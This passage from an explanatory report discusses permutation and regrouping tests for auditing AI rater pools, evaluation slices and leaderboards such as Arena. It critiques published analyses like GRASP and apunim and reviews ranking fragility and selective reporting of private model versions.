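To test an annotation pool, the auditor would draw random subsets of the eligible raters, each matching the real pool's size and quotas, and recompute the target from each subset's judgments. This version is also a proposal, and it works only if many raters have judged the same items.

A few datasets have enough raters judging the same prompts to build a neutral ensemble. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes the Community Alignment dataset, in which more than 2,500 prompts have judgments from at least ten raters each. If a pipeline used three judgments per prompt, ten raters could form 120 different panels for each prompt.

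The PluriHarms data are even better suited, because every rater scored every prompt. To find out whether chance explains the 17 labels that changed under Ghafouri and colleagues' consistency filter, an auditor could draw 999 random halves of the raters, apply the same majority procedure to each, and count the changed labels.

When the overlap is too small, a model can fill in the missing judgments. *Jury Learning* (2022) describes a model that predicts how individual raters would judge an item. In a test on 550 panels of ten raters, its predictions of a panel's average rating were off by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.41 for a model that ignored who was on the panel.

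Predicted judgments are usually less varied than real ones. If the auditor compared the real pool's actual judgments with the predicted judgments of random pools, the real pool might look unusual for that reason alone. Using predictions for the real pool as well would avoid this problem, but the test would then detect only the kinds of bias the model can predict.

For an evaluation slice, the auditor shuffles prompts, votes or tasks instead of raters. Suppose model A beats model B on 480 of 1,000 prompts, but the developer reports a slice of 100 prompts on which A wins 60. Fewer than 1% of random slices of 100 would favor A that strongly. This comparison is fair only if the developer could have reported any 100 prompts. If the slice consists of every coding prompt over a certain length, the auditor needs to compare it with slices defined in a similar way, which are much harder to identify.

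### What to measure

The test is valid for any statistic that the auditor fixes in advance. Chikina and colleagues add that only how the statistic ranks the alternatives matters. An auditor who uses the lead of one response over another will get the same p-value as one who converts that lead into a win probability. The choice of statistic determines which kinds of manipulation the test can detect.

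A good candidate is the reward gap on contested items, the average difference in score between two kinds of response on prompts where raters disagree. The auditor should pick these prompts from the pooled judgments so the choice does not depend on the grouping. The gap responds to small changes and shows which side benefits. In the earlier example of 90 raters in three equal groups, response A took a narrow lead because 29 of its 39 supporters were in one group. A random grouping would put about 13 of them in each group, give or take about two, and leave B ahead by roughly 0.27. Fewer than one in a trillion random groupings would put A ahead.

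Counting flipped labels takes less computation because it requires no training. A label is flipped when the grouped and pooled results for a pair favor different responses. Any grouping may flip some labels, and a plain count does not show the direction. A grouping that flips 30 labels towards cautious answers gets the same count as one that flips 15 each way. The auditor should therefore subtract the flips in one direction from those in the other. Even then, a narrow reversal counts as much as a large one.

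A model's rank is the easiest result to explain to the public, but it is a coarse measure, like the number of seats won in an election. If a model comes first under the actual grouping and also under 30% of random groupings, the p-value is about 30%, even if the actual grouping greatly increased its lead. Rank makes more sense when the dispute is about which model came first.

An auditor who tries all three statistics and reports the lowest p-value could have up to a 15% chance of a false alarm at the 5% threshold. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by three. *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) shows how to combine such corrections with stopping early. Its guarantee holds however the statistics depend on each other, provided that the correction is also valid under any dependence. That condition matters here because all three statistics come from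 the same judgments.

### The cost of refitting

A laptop can recompute the target thousands of times in seconds if the rule only counts or averages labels. Testing a pipeline that trains a reward model takes far more compute. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) compiles published figures for training one, which range from a few GPU-hours to several thousand.

One of the reward models in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* took about 120 GPU-hours to train, or five days on one graphics processor. At that rate, training a reward model for each of 999 random groupings would take about 120,000 GPU-hours, and training a language model against each one would take more. An auditor with limited computing time would therefore test only the reward models and not the language models trained against them, even though that last training step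 can magnify a slight bias.

An auditor can use far fewer groupings. With a plan fixed in advance, 19 are enough to reach the 5% threshold if none is as extreme as the actual one. But an auditor who finds one that is, and then decides to continue, has broken the plan. Fischer and Ramdas offer a test that the auditor can watch and stop at any time. It treats each comparison as a bet on whether the next random draw will be less extreme than the actual result, and rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level once the bets have multiplied the initial stake by 20. With one of their settings, that takes 39 draws if none is as extreme as the actual result, or at most 200 if no more than five are. At 120 GPU-hours each, 39 reward models would take 4,680 GPU-hours. An older method by Besag and Clifford also stops early, but only when the actual result looks ordinary.

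Cheaper models save even more. A language model can convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The auditor computes the embeddings once, freezes them, and trains only a small model on top for each grouping. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, compared the time needed to train different reward models on 10,000 examples and evaluate them on 4,000:

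| Reward model | Hardware | Time for one fit | Time for 1,000 fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on embeddings | CPU | 8 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| Small neural network on embeddings | CPU | 28 seconds | 7.8 hours |
| Language model with 2 billion parameters | One older GPU | 4,755 seconds | 55 days |

Computing the embeddings requires extra computation, but only once. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), embedding about 1.4 million responses took around 16 GPU-hours. Influence functions, which estimate how a result would change if some of the data were removed, are another way to avoid retraining.

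The test can be valid even if it uses a small, inaccurate reward model, because any fixed procedure is allowed. But the auditor must also refit that small model under the actual grouping. Otherwise, the developer's full-sized model might stand out from the 999 small ones simply because it is larger. The random starting values used in training could also create a difference, so the actual grouping needs a fresh fit under the same conditions as the others.

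A small model may miss a bias that the full-sized reward model learned. In tests with simulated raters, Sun and colleagues found that small models on embeddings matched the language model on harmlessness but did worse on helpfulness, especially when there was plenty of accurate data. Before relying on the small version, an auditor could train the full-sized model on perhaps ten of the random groupings and check whether both versions rank them in a similar order.

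## Random regrouping tests already run on rater data

Researchers have already compared real groups of raters with random ones to test whether people of the same gender, age or ethnicity give similar judgments of AI responses and online comments. They kept the judgments fixed, reassigned the demographic labels at random many times, and recomputed a measure of agreement each time. This procedure covers much of an outlier analysis, but it lacks a developer's rules for forming groups and an aggregated target to recompute.

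### Shuffling raters' profiles

Most annotation tasks use three to five raters per item, which is too few for this kind of test. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, published two datasets with far more raters per item, both made up of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In DICES-350, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations for safety. In DICES-990, each of the 990 conversations has about 70 ratings from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the DICES-350 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 all judged every conversation, so an analyst can regroup them in any way and each group will still have ratings for all 350.

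In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) introduced a shuffle test for rater groups, using these 104 raters. They counted a rater as judging a conversation unsafe if the rater had flagged any safety problem in it. They then measured how much a group's members agreed with each other and with everyone else, on scales where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The group association index is the first measure divided by the second, so a value above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders.

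To test an index, the researchers kept each rater's answers together and randomly reassigned the demographic profiles among the raters. The profiles of the nine White men in the pool, for example, went to nine random raters. After many shuffles, they counted how often the random group had a more extreme index than the real one. Because each rater's answers stay together, the test accounts for personal habits that affect all 350 of a rater's answers.

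Neither age nor gender mattered on its own, but combinations of race and gender did. White men had the highest index, at 1.26, because they strongly tended to call conversations safe. Asian women had the lowest, at 0.54, which means they agreed with outsiders more than with each other. Of roughly 60 results for agreement within groups, agreement with outsiders and the index, 17 were significant at the 5% level. Only two remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. These were the index for White men and the high agreement between Latina women and everyone else.

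The correction matters more because the published p-value is too small. When the real value is below the median of the shuffled values, the formula counts only the shuffles with lower values, and when it is above the median, only those with higher values. The p-value therefore can't exceed 50%, and a group with meaningless labels falls under the 5% threshold about 10% of the time. Chance alone would produce about six significant results out of 60. Doubling the p-value would fix this. The formula also doesn't add 1 to count the actual grouping.

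Prabhakaran and colleagues found many more differences in D3, a dataset in which 4,309 people from eight world regions judged how offensive 4,554 social media posts were. Six of the eight regions had a significantly high index, and three remained significant after correction. Each post has about 24 raters, including at least three from each region, but the published procedure shuffles profiles across the whole pool. A given region would then have fewer than two raters on about 18% of posts, leaving no pair to compare. Shuffling only among people who judged the same batch of posts would preserve the original balance.

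Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, applied the same measures to political groups, with 1,000 shuffles and no correction for multiple tests. They then removed raters with low quality scores and repeated the analysis. In a set of 2,338 YouTube comments, seven results became significant and seven lost significance. They note that this is about as many false positives as one would expect, and they treat their p-values only as a rough guide to which differences are more likely to be real.

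In the second dataset, a sample of 5,000 comments rated for toxicity, Republican men initially had the lowest agreement of any group, 0.155. After the filter removed 17 of the 803 raters, 12 of them Republicans, agreement among Republican men rose to 0.372, the second highest. The quality score is higher for raters who agree with others, so some increase was inevitable. But a measure that changes this much when 2% of the raters are removed is weak evidence about the group as a whole.

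### Polarization within groups

Agreement among raters can mislead when a small minority sees something that everyone else misses. *Quantifying and Attributing Polarization to Annotator Groups* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) therefore measures polarization, meaning whether an item's ratings form more than one cluster. Its measure, nDFU, is 0 when a histogram of the ratings has a single peak and 1 when the ratings are completely split.

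For each item, they compute the nDFU of the ratings from one group, such as women. They also divide the same ratings at random into groups of the real sizes, 100 times, and compute the nDFU of those. After averaging over all sufficiently polarized items, they calculate a score called apunim, short for "aposteriori unimodality":

apunim = (P_group − P_random) / (1 − P_random)

Here P_group is the average polarization within the real group and P_random is the average within random groups. The paper gives a hypothetical example of a misogynistic comment that most women call toxic and most men do not. The nDFU is 0.62 across all ratings, 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men. If random groups also average 0.62, women score (0.10 − 0.62) / 0.38 = −1.37 and men score −0.66.

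Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos analyzed four datasets. For DICES, they used only the ratings on unfair bias. The other two, which they call Kumar and Sap, contain online posts rated for toxicity and hate speech. They list 43 significant groups, including these:

| Dataset | Ratings per item | Some significant apunim scores |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 123 | African American −0.04, Asian +0.07 |
| DICES-990 | about 73 | High school or less −0.08, Generation Z +0.06 |
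| Sap | 5 to 6 | Black −0.30, White +0.14, women −0.18, men +0.09 |
| Kumar | about 5 | Religion unimportant −0.08, religion very important +0.05 |

The paper's explanation of the signs contradicts its formula. According to the explanation, a positive score means that a group's members agree with each other but disagree with outsiders, and a negative score means that they disagree among themselves. The formula gives the opposite signs. In the misogyny example, women and men each agree among themselves, but both scores are negative. The accompanying software, apunim, follows the formula. In its *Usage Examples*, two groups with opposed views and little internal disagreement score −1.35 and −1.78. These scores also fall outside the paper's stated range of −1 to 1.

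If the published scores follow the formula too, several of the paper's conclusions reverse. The paper describes less educated raters as more divided among themselves, and very religious raters as agreeing with each other but not with everyone else. Under the formula, raters with a high school education or less agree with each other more than random groups do, and very religious raters agree with each other less than random groups do. The GRASP results weakly support this reading. In DICES-350, agreement was somewhat higher than expected among Black raters and somewhat lower among Asian raters, which matches what −0.04 and +0.07 mean under the formula. The support is weak because neither GRASP result was significant and GRASP used all the safety questions.

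The paper is also inconsistent about the DICES data. Its overview swaps the numbers of raters per conversation, giving 123 for DICES-990 and 70 to 76 for DICES-350. The dataset catalog of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, lists 43,050 rows for DICES-350, which is 350 × 123, and *SimBench* (2025) reports an average of 72 responses per question for DICES-990. An appendix to the apunim paper has the correct numbers, so the swap probably did not affect the analysis. A more serious error involves the scores for DICES-990. The main results give −0.133 for Latino raters and −0.120 for White raters, while the appendix gives −0.003 and −0.020. The appendix figures match those for DICES-350, which suggests that someone copied them into the wrong table.

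Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also kept the 19 DICES-350 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor work. Based on the group sizes in the two papers, six of the 19 were African American and five were Asian. Those are the only two groups with significant scores in that dataset, so careless ratings may have contributed to the result.

To find out how many raters the method needs, the researchers repeatedly drew samples of different sizes and checked how much the polarization estimate varied. The estimate stabilized at about 20 raters per item. That does not show that a test with 20 raters would detect a real difference, and a group that makes up a fifth of such a pool would have only four ratings per item. The Kumar and Sap datasets have far fewer than 20 raters per item, yet they account for 32 of the 43 significant groups.

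### How extra draws can create significance

A permutation test would rank the real group's score among the scores of random groups. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos tried one but found that it required too much computation. According to their paper, they instead used a t-test to compare the real score with the average of the 100 random scores.

That t-test checks whether the real score differs from the average random score, when it should check whether the real score differs from those that random groups commonly produce. It divides the gap by the standard error of the average, which shrinks as the number of draws grows, so even an ordinary gap becomes significant with enough draws.

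Suppose the real score is half a standard deviation above the random average, and the random scores follow a bell curve. About 62% of random groups are at least that far from the average, so the real group is unremarkable. Yet the t-test soon rejects the null hypothesis:

| Random draws | p-value from the t-test | p-value from ranking (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | about 0.62 |
| 25 | 0.02 | about 0.62 |
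| 100 | 0.000003 | about 0.62 |
| 1,000 | less than 10⁻⁴⁰ | about 0.62 |

More draws make the ranking more precise but don't push its p-value towards zero. With 100 draws, the t-test would call a randomly chosen group significant at the 5% level about 84% of the time. The study corrects for testing several groups at once, but this barely helps, since even a 1% threshold would give a false alarm 79% of the time. apunim's *Module Documentation* says that more draws make the method more accurate, but with this t-test they would also produce more false alarms.

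Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos first considered testing whether the score differs from zero, but rejected the idea because it would cause too many false alarms. However, their software uses the same random draws for the baseline and the test, so the average random score is always exactly zero, and the test they adopted is the same as the one they rejected.

The published results suggest that the software may not use the t-test described in the paper. That test should flag most groups even if the labels are unrelated to the ratings, but only two of the 13 groups in DICES-350 were significant at the 5% level. The p-values in the library's example, 0.11 and 0.13, are also much too large for a t-test on 100 draws, and are closer to what you would get by ranking the real result among the random ones. The example has two comments, each with three ratings from group A and three from group B. There are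 400 ways to reassign the ratings, and 12 of them leave group A with a single peak on both comments, as in the real data. That gives a p-value of 3%, or 12% after doubling it once for a two-sided test and again for testing two groups. The software may therefore be sounder than the paper's description of it, but the significance of the 43 groups remains uncertain until someone reconciles the software with that description.

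Ranking the 100 scores that the researchers had already computed would have taken almost no extra work. With 100 draws, the smallest possible two-sided p-value would be about 2%, which is too coarse for testing five groups at once, but 199 draws would be enough. Analyzing 100 draws took no more than a minute for each of three datasets and about 12 hours for the fourth, Kumar, so 199 draws would take about a day.

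The software also shuffles each item's ratings separately, a problem that ranking would not solve. Its inputs include each rating's group and item, but not who gave it. In DICES-350, a real group has the same members for every conversation, while a random group gets new members each time. Raters' personal habits therefore cancel out across conversations in the random groups but not in the real one, so an ordinary group can look extreme. If the score were a simple average and each rater had a constant lean across all 350 conversations, separate shuffling would understate the chance variation by a factor of about 19. Prabhakaran and colleagues avoided this by shuffling whole profiles.

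### Statistics that shuffling cannot change

A valid shuffle is still useless if it never changes the test statistic. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *AgentFairBench*, a study of whether AI models discriminate when screening job applicants, recommending loans or assessing patients. They gave models six versions of each profile, identical except for names that suggested different races and genders. One natural measure of discrimination is the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores, averaged over all profiles.

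Shuffling the six group labels within each profile cannot test that gap, because it only changes which group gets which score. The highest and lowest scores stay the same, so every shuffle gives the same gap as the real data. With B shuffles, the p-value is (1 + B) / (1 + B) = 1, however strongly the model discriminates.

Morla and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging each group's scores over all profiles before taking the gap between the highest and lowest averages. Suppose a model scores one of six groups 5 points below the others on each of 24 profiles. The gap between averages is 5 points with the real labels, but shuffling usually makes it much smaller because it spreads the low scores over all six groups. Their software blocks shuffle tests on the first measure.

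An auditor of rater groups could make the same mistake by renaming the groups without moving any raters between them, or by choosing a statistic that depends only on the pooled ratings. Computing the statistic for a few random groupings would reveal the problem. However, a p-value of 1 can also be informative. If the statistic is the aggregated target itself and the developer uses a partition-invariant rule, the p-value is 1 because regrouping cannot change the result.

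The random grouping must also have as many groups as the real one. An earlier draft of Morla and colleagues' paper compared the gap across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs, and reported a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity. For normally distributed scores, the expected ratio is 2.25 even without discrimination, because the range of six numbers tends to be wider than the range of two. Similarly, an auditor who compared the spread across six rater groups with the spread between two random halves would find a difference where there was none.

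### Agreement within groups and the result of a vote

A sound shuffle test can show that a demographic label is associated with how people judge, but not that grouping raters by that label changed an aggregated target. GRASP and apunim don't compute such a target, and nobody chose the demographic groups in order to combine their votes.

Running the same kind of test on a developer's own groups would not be enough either, because agreement within groups can be a poor guide to the result. In the earlier example of 25 raters in five groups of five, nine raters support a response and 16 oppose it. There are 50 pairs of raters who share a group, and an auditor could count how many of those pairs agree:

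| Supporters in the five groups | Pairs that agree | Random groupings with at least as much agreement | Result for the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 | 32 of 50 | 7.0% | wins |
| 5, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 46 of 50 | 0.005% | loses |

At the 5% threshold, a test of agreement would flag the second grouping, which gives the same result as a vote of all 25 raters, but not the first, in which the minority wins. A test based on the result itself would flag the first, because the nine supporters win in only 0.49% of random groupings.

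The DICES-350 ratings could support a random regrouping test. An analyst could let each of the five racial groups vote on whether a conversation is unsafe, label the conversation by majority vote of the groups, and count the conversations labeled unsafe. Repeating this with the 104 raters shuffled into groups of the same sizes would show whether grouping by race changes the labels more than random grouping does. No published study appears to have done this.

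## Evaluation slices and model leaderboards

Ranking AI models requires choosing which votes and prompts to count, and these choices can change the order of the models even when every vote stays the same, much as regrouping raters can change an aggregated target. The best-known public ranking is Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. It suits an outlier analysis better than most feedback pipelines because its operator publishes the ranking code, some of the votes and a log of changes.

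### How votes become ranks

A visitor to Arena enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. It gives extra weight to votes on rare pairings, then converts the scores to a scale like Elo, the chess rating system. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

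The top models are often very close. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists claude-fable-5 first in the first week of September 2026 with 1507 ± 5 points, and claude-opus-4-6-high second with 1505 ± 4. A 2-point lead means winning about 50.3% of votes.

Arena therefore publishes a rank spread beside each rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of its own. By this measure, either of the top two models in September could have ranked first.

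### Which votes count

Arena publishes separate rankings for languages, occupational fields and kinds of prompt, and it filters the votes before fitting any of them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* gives the size of some of these slices and filters:

| Choice | Extent |
|---|---|
| Count only prompts in the Hard category | About a third of prompts |
| Count only prompts in the Expert category | 5.5% of prompts |
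| Limit the votes on the most repeated prompts | Removes about 10% of votes |
| Drop conversations in which users try to identify a model | Removes less than 4% of votes |

Some changes apply to votes Arena already has. In October 2025, it narrowed the Coding category to exclude prompts that only looked like code, and applied the new rule to old votes. In July 2026, it limited claude-fable-5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from July 1 onwards, without giving a reason in the log. Other changes add votes from new sources. Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from comparisons it inserts into ordinary chats, where prompts tend to be longer and harder and more often involve coding.

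Arena can also adjust for style, because voters tend to favor long, heavily formatted answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add terms to the Bradley–Terry model for differences in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. With length alone, the log-odds that A beats B become

r(A) − r(B) + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

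The fit estimates γ together with the models' scores. Length had the largest effect of the four features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

The adjusted ranking may not be more accurate. Step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, so the adjustment may remove credit that a model earned. Which style features to adjust for is also a choice. Arena later tried adding emojis and sentiment, and the data company Scale adjusts for loading time on its own leaderboard, according to Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

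Retiring a model can affect the ones that remain. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated votes on four models while the prompts shifted from one kind of task to another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. When D left halfway through, B kept its early wins against D and avoided the later losses to it. B and C finished higher, and A and D lower, than when all four models stayed. Arena's prompts have also shifted, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

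Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, ran a more drastic test on Arena-55k, a public set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. They deleted every vote that involved one influential model, 6.2% of the total. This changed the ranks of 28 other models, one of them by ten places. Retiring a model on Arena should usually have a smaller effect, because Arena still counts the old votes on retired models.

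### Influence functions

To find the votes that matter most, a researcher could remove them in every possible combination and refit the model each time. This is impractical, since Arena-55k contains about 1.65 billion pairs of votes. Influence functions estimate the effect of a vote without refitting. Give every vote a weight of 1, then change one vote's weight slightly. The fitted scores change at the rate

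−H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient, with respect to the models' scores, of that vote's term in the sum that the fit minimizes. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole sum, and it measures how strongly the votes together constrain the scores. Removing a vote changes its weight from 1 to 0, so the estimated change in the scores is H⁻¹g. The estimated effect of removing several votes is the sum of their individual effects.

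Suppose there are only two models and A wins 510 of 1,000 votes. The fit puts A ahead by log(510/490), or 0.0400. For a vote that A won, g is −0.49, and H is 1,000 × 0.51 × 0.49. Removing that vote therefore lowers A's lead by about

0.49 / (1,000 × 0.51 × 0.49) = 1/510 = 0.00196

At that rate, A falls behind after 21 removals, which is also the exact answer. Flipping a vote from A to B changes the margin by two, so 11 flips are enough.

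With many models, surprising votes have the most influence. If the fit gives A a 90% chance of beating C, a vote for C has nine times as much influence as a vote for A.

### Targeted changes and random changes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, used influence functions to look for small sets of votes whose removal would change the top model, then refitted the ranking exactly to confirm each result. In Arena-55k, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. Both votes were losses to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

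Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the approach to flipping and adding votes. The smallest numbers of changes that the two teams found were:

| Dataset | Votes or games | Removals, Huang and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Flips, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-55k | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | About 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
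| MT-Bench (human judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |

The two teams may have treated ties differently. Neither search is guaranteed to find the smallest possible set, so the true minimum could be lower than either team's figure.

Changing the MT-Bench ranking required removing 2.7% of the votes, by far the largest share among the AI rankings. MT-Bench uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, and Huang and colleagues suggest that both make its ranking more robust. A wider gap at the top may also be part of the explanation, since MT-Bench covers only six models and a ranking is harder to change when the scores are further apart. Expert judges can't be the whole explanation, because a version with AI judges also required removing 40 of 2,400 votes.

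Swapping two nearly tied models doesn't mean much, so Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter standard, in which the lower model had to end up far enough ahead that the two confidence intervals no longer overlapped. They tested one chosen boundary in each dataset, not first place. Between ranks 22 and 23 in Arena-55k, the removals needed rose from 2 to 19 and the flips from 1 to 12. They report that the stricter standard took 13 times as many changes on average. This matches their results for flips, but the average for removals is about 32 times, mainly because WebDev Arena went from 3 to 342.

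They also compared targeted changes with random ones, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Flipping 30 chosen votes in Arena-55k lowered τ to about 0.985, so about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order. Removing 30 chosen votes lowered it to about 0.994, so about six pairs changed order. Thirty random flips or removals barely changed the ranking.

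Outlier analysis tests whether an operator's choice of votes changes a leaderboard more than random choices of the same size do. Suppose an operator discards 30 votes as suspicious and six pairs of models change order. An auditor could discard 30 random votes from the original set instead, do this 999 times, and count the reversed pairs each time. If none of the random removals reversed six or more pairs, the p-value would be 0.001, and the operator would have to explain why its choice of votes had such an unusual effect.

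### Why fragility is not evidence of manipulation

Neither study shows that anyone manipulated a leaderboard. The researchers searched for the most damaging changes, so the changes they found were bound to look extreme beside random ones. An outlier analysis has to start from a choice that somebody actually made, such as a filter, a category or a reported slice. Similarly, some groupings of 25 raters let nine supporters win, but that doesn't mean a developer used one.

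In the basketball data, removing 17 of 109,892 games, or 0.016%, changes the top team. That is a smaller share than most of the AI leaderboards required. It is no reason to think that anyone fixed the games, because when two competitors are almost equal, a few results will always decide which comes first.

When a ranking is fragile, first place may mean little, and a manipulator would not have to change much. Huang and colleagues see fragility as a sign of noisy data, and suggest collecting voters' confidence levels and using prompts that separate the models better. Oyarhoseini and colleagues recommend reporting fragile rankings more cautiously or collecting more data, rather than treating the data as invalid.

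### Private tests and selective reporting

A developer can also influence a ranking by choosing which of its results to publish. Singh and colleagues examined data on 2 million Arena comparisons and 243 models. They found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and then publish only the best. They traced 27 such versions tested between January and March 2025 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. The researchers disclose in their paper that several of them work at Cohere, which also submits models to Arena.

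Picking the highest score biases the result upward even if all the versions are equally good, because each score contains some random error. The highest of two scores is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average, the highest of ten by 1.5, and the highest of 27 by 2.0. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, submitted to demonstrate this effect, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

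Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes only the higher score is taking advantage of that noise.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the bias. Singh and colleagues reported two figures from a simulation, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions and a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. These can't both be right, since testing more versions cannot lower the expected maximum. Arena objected that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is plausible if the versions are equally good, because the standard error with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents is about 6 points, and the best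 of 50 scores would be about 14 points too high.

This kind of bias shrinks as new votes arrive. If 3,000 early votes overstate a model's score by 11 points, another 27,000 unbiased votes reduce the error to about 1 point, which is still half the gap between first and second place in September 2026.

If the versions really differ, the gain lasts. Arena regards this as a benefit, because its votes help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers with more attempts will find the version that best suits Arena's voters, which may not be better at anything else. In one experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate against another model on Arena-Hard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell slightly. Arena replied that Arena-Hard has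 only 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard.

Arena also denied favoring large companies. It said it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that any developer could test models privately, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Singh and colleagues had found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about private testing.

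Another dispute was largely about what counts as an open model. Arena rejected a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the data and gave 40.9% instead. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. The paper estimated that these had 8.9% of the data and that models with downloadable weights had another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. By late October 2026, Arena had clearly adopted only the last, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*:

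| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Developers receive private results and can withdraw an unreleased model |
| Set a strict limit on private versions, for example three at a time | Developers can test several versions, subject to Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
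| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena also made changes of its own. In its 2025 reply, it promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived, but only if more than ten models had been in private testing at the same time. The rule it introduced in September 2025 covers every model that Arena first tested anonymously, but requires only "enough" new votes. A developer who wants a score listed before a model's public release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical.

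The fourth recommendation concerned how often each model appears. Singh and colleagues had found that some models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for the smaller company Reka. Arena said it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still gave extra sampling of new and leading models as an example of its adjustments. The October version omits the example but still allows adjustments.

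An outside auditor can't test for selective reporting while the other scores remain private, because they have nothing to compare the published score with. A slice of public votes is easier to test.

### A test for reported slices

Suppose a developer announces that its model leads on a particular set of difficult prompts. This doesn't show that the developer picked the slice for its result, because rankings often differ between slices through chance or topic alone, as they did between regions in PRISM. An auditor could compare the reported slice with random slices of the same size and difficulty, though this test is still a proposal. The auditor would first sort the prompts into difficulty levels, using information that doesn't depend on the model under test, such as other models' results. Each random slice would then contain as many prompts from each level as the reported slice does. A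 suitable test statistic is the model's lead over its closest rival in the reported slice.

Suppose models A and B compete on 10,000 prompts, with one vote on each. A wins 45% of the 7,000 ordinary prompts and 60% of the 3,000 hard ones, so B wins overall with 50.5%. A's developer reports a slice of 550 prompts, 440 of them hard, on which A wins 325, or 59%. A would do at least that well on only a few in a million random slices of 550 prompts. But if every random slice must also contain 440 hard prompts and 110 ordinary ones, A would do at least that well on about 15% of them.

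The slice therefore favors A mainly because it contains so many hard prompts. If A had won 350 of the 550, fewer than one in 1,000 matched slices would have favored it as strongly, and difficulty would no longer explain the result. Matching on difficulty is fair only if the developer had a good reason to concentrate on hard prompts. If people dispute that emphasis, matching removes the effect that the auditor should measure.

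When Singh and colleagues removed duplicate prompts from 197,217 Arena conversations, they lost about 20% on average. If the reported slice includes every copy of a prompt, the random slices should also keep copies together. Otherwise they will vary too little, and an ordinary slice may look extreme.

The developer may also have looked at many slices before choosing one. With 20 independent slices and no real advantage in any of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the 5% threshold by luck. If the developer chose from a known list of categories, the auditor can account for this search by repeatedly shuffling the category labels among prompts of similar difficulty and recording the model's best category result after each shuffle. The auditor then compares the model's best result on the real categories with these shuffled results.

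LMArena released Arena-Rank, the software behind its leaderboards, with an example that computes a ranking from a public set of votes in a few lines of code. An outside auditor could use it to test reported slices of those votes, but testing a filter would also require the votes that the filter removed. For example, Singh and colleagues note that Arena removes duplicates before it releases data, so nobody outside the company can use those releases to compare the duplicate filter with random removals.

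## What the test misses and what an outlier does not prove

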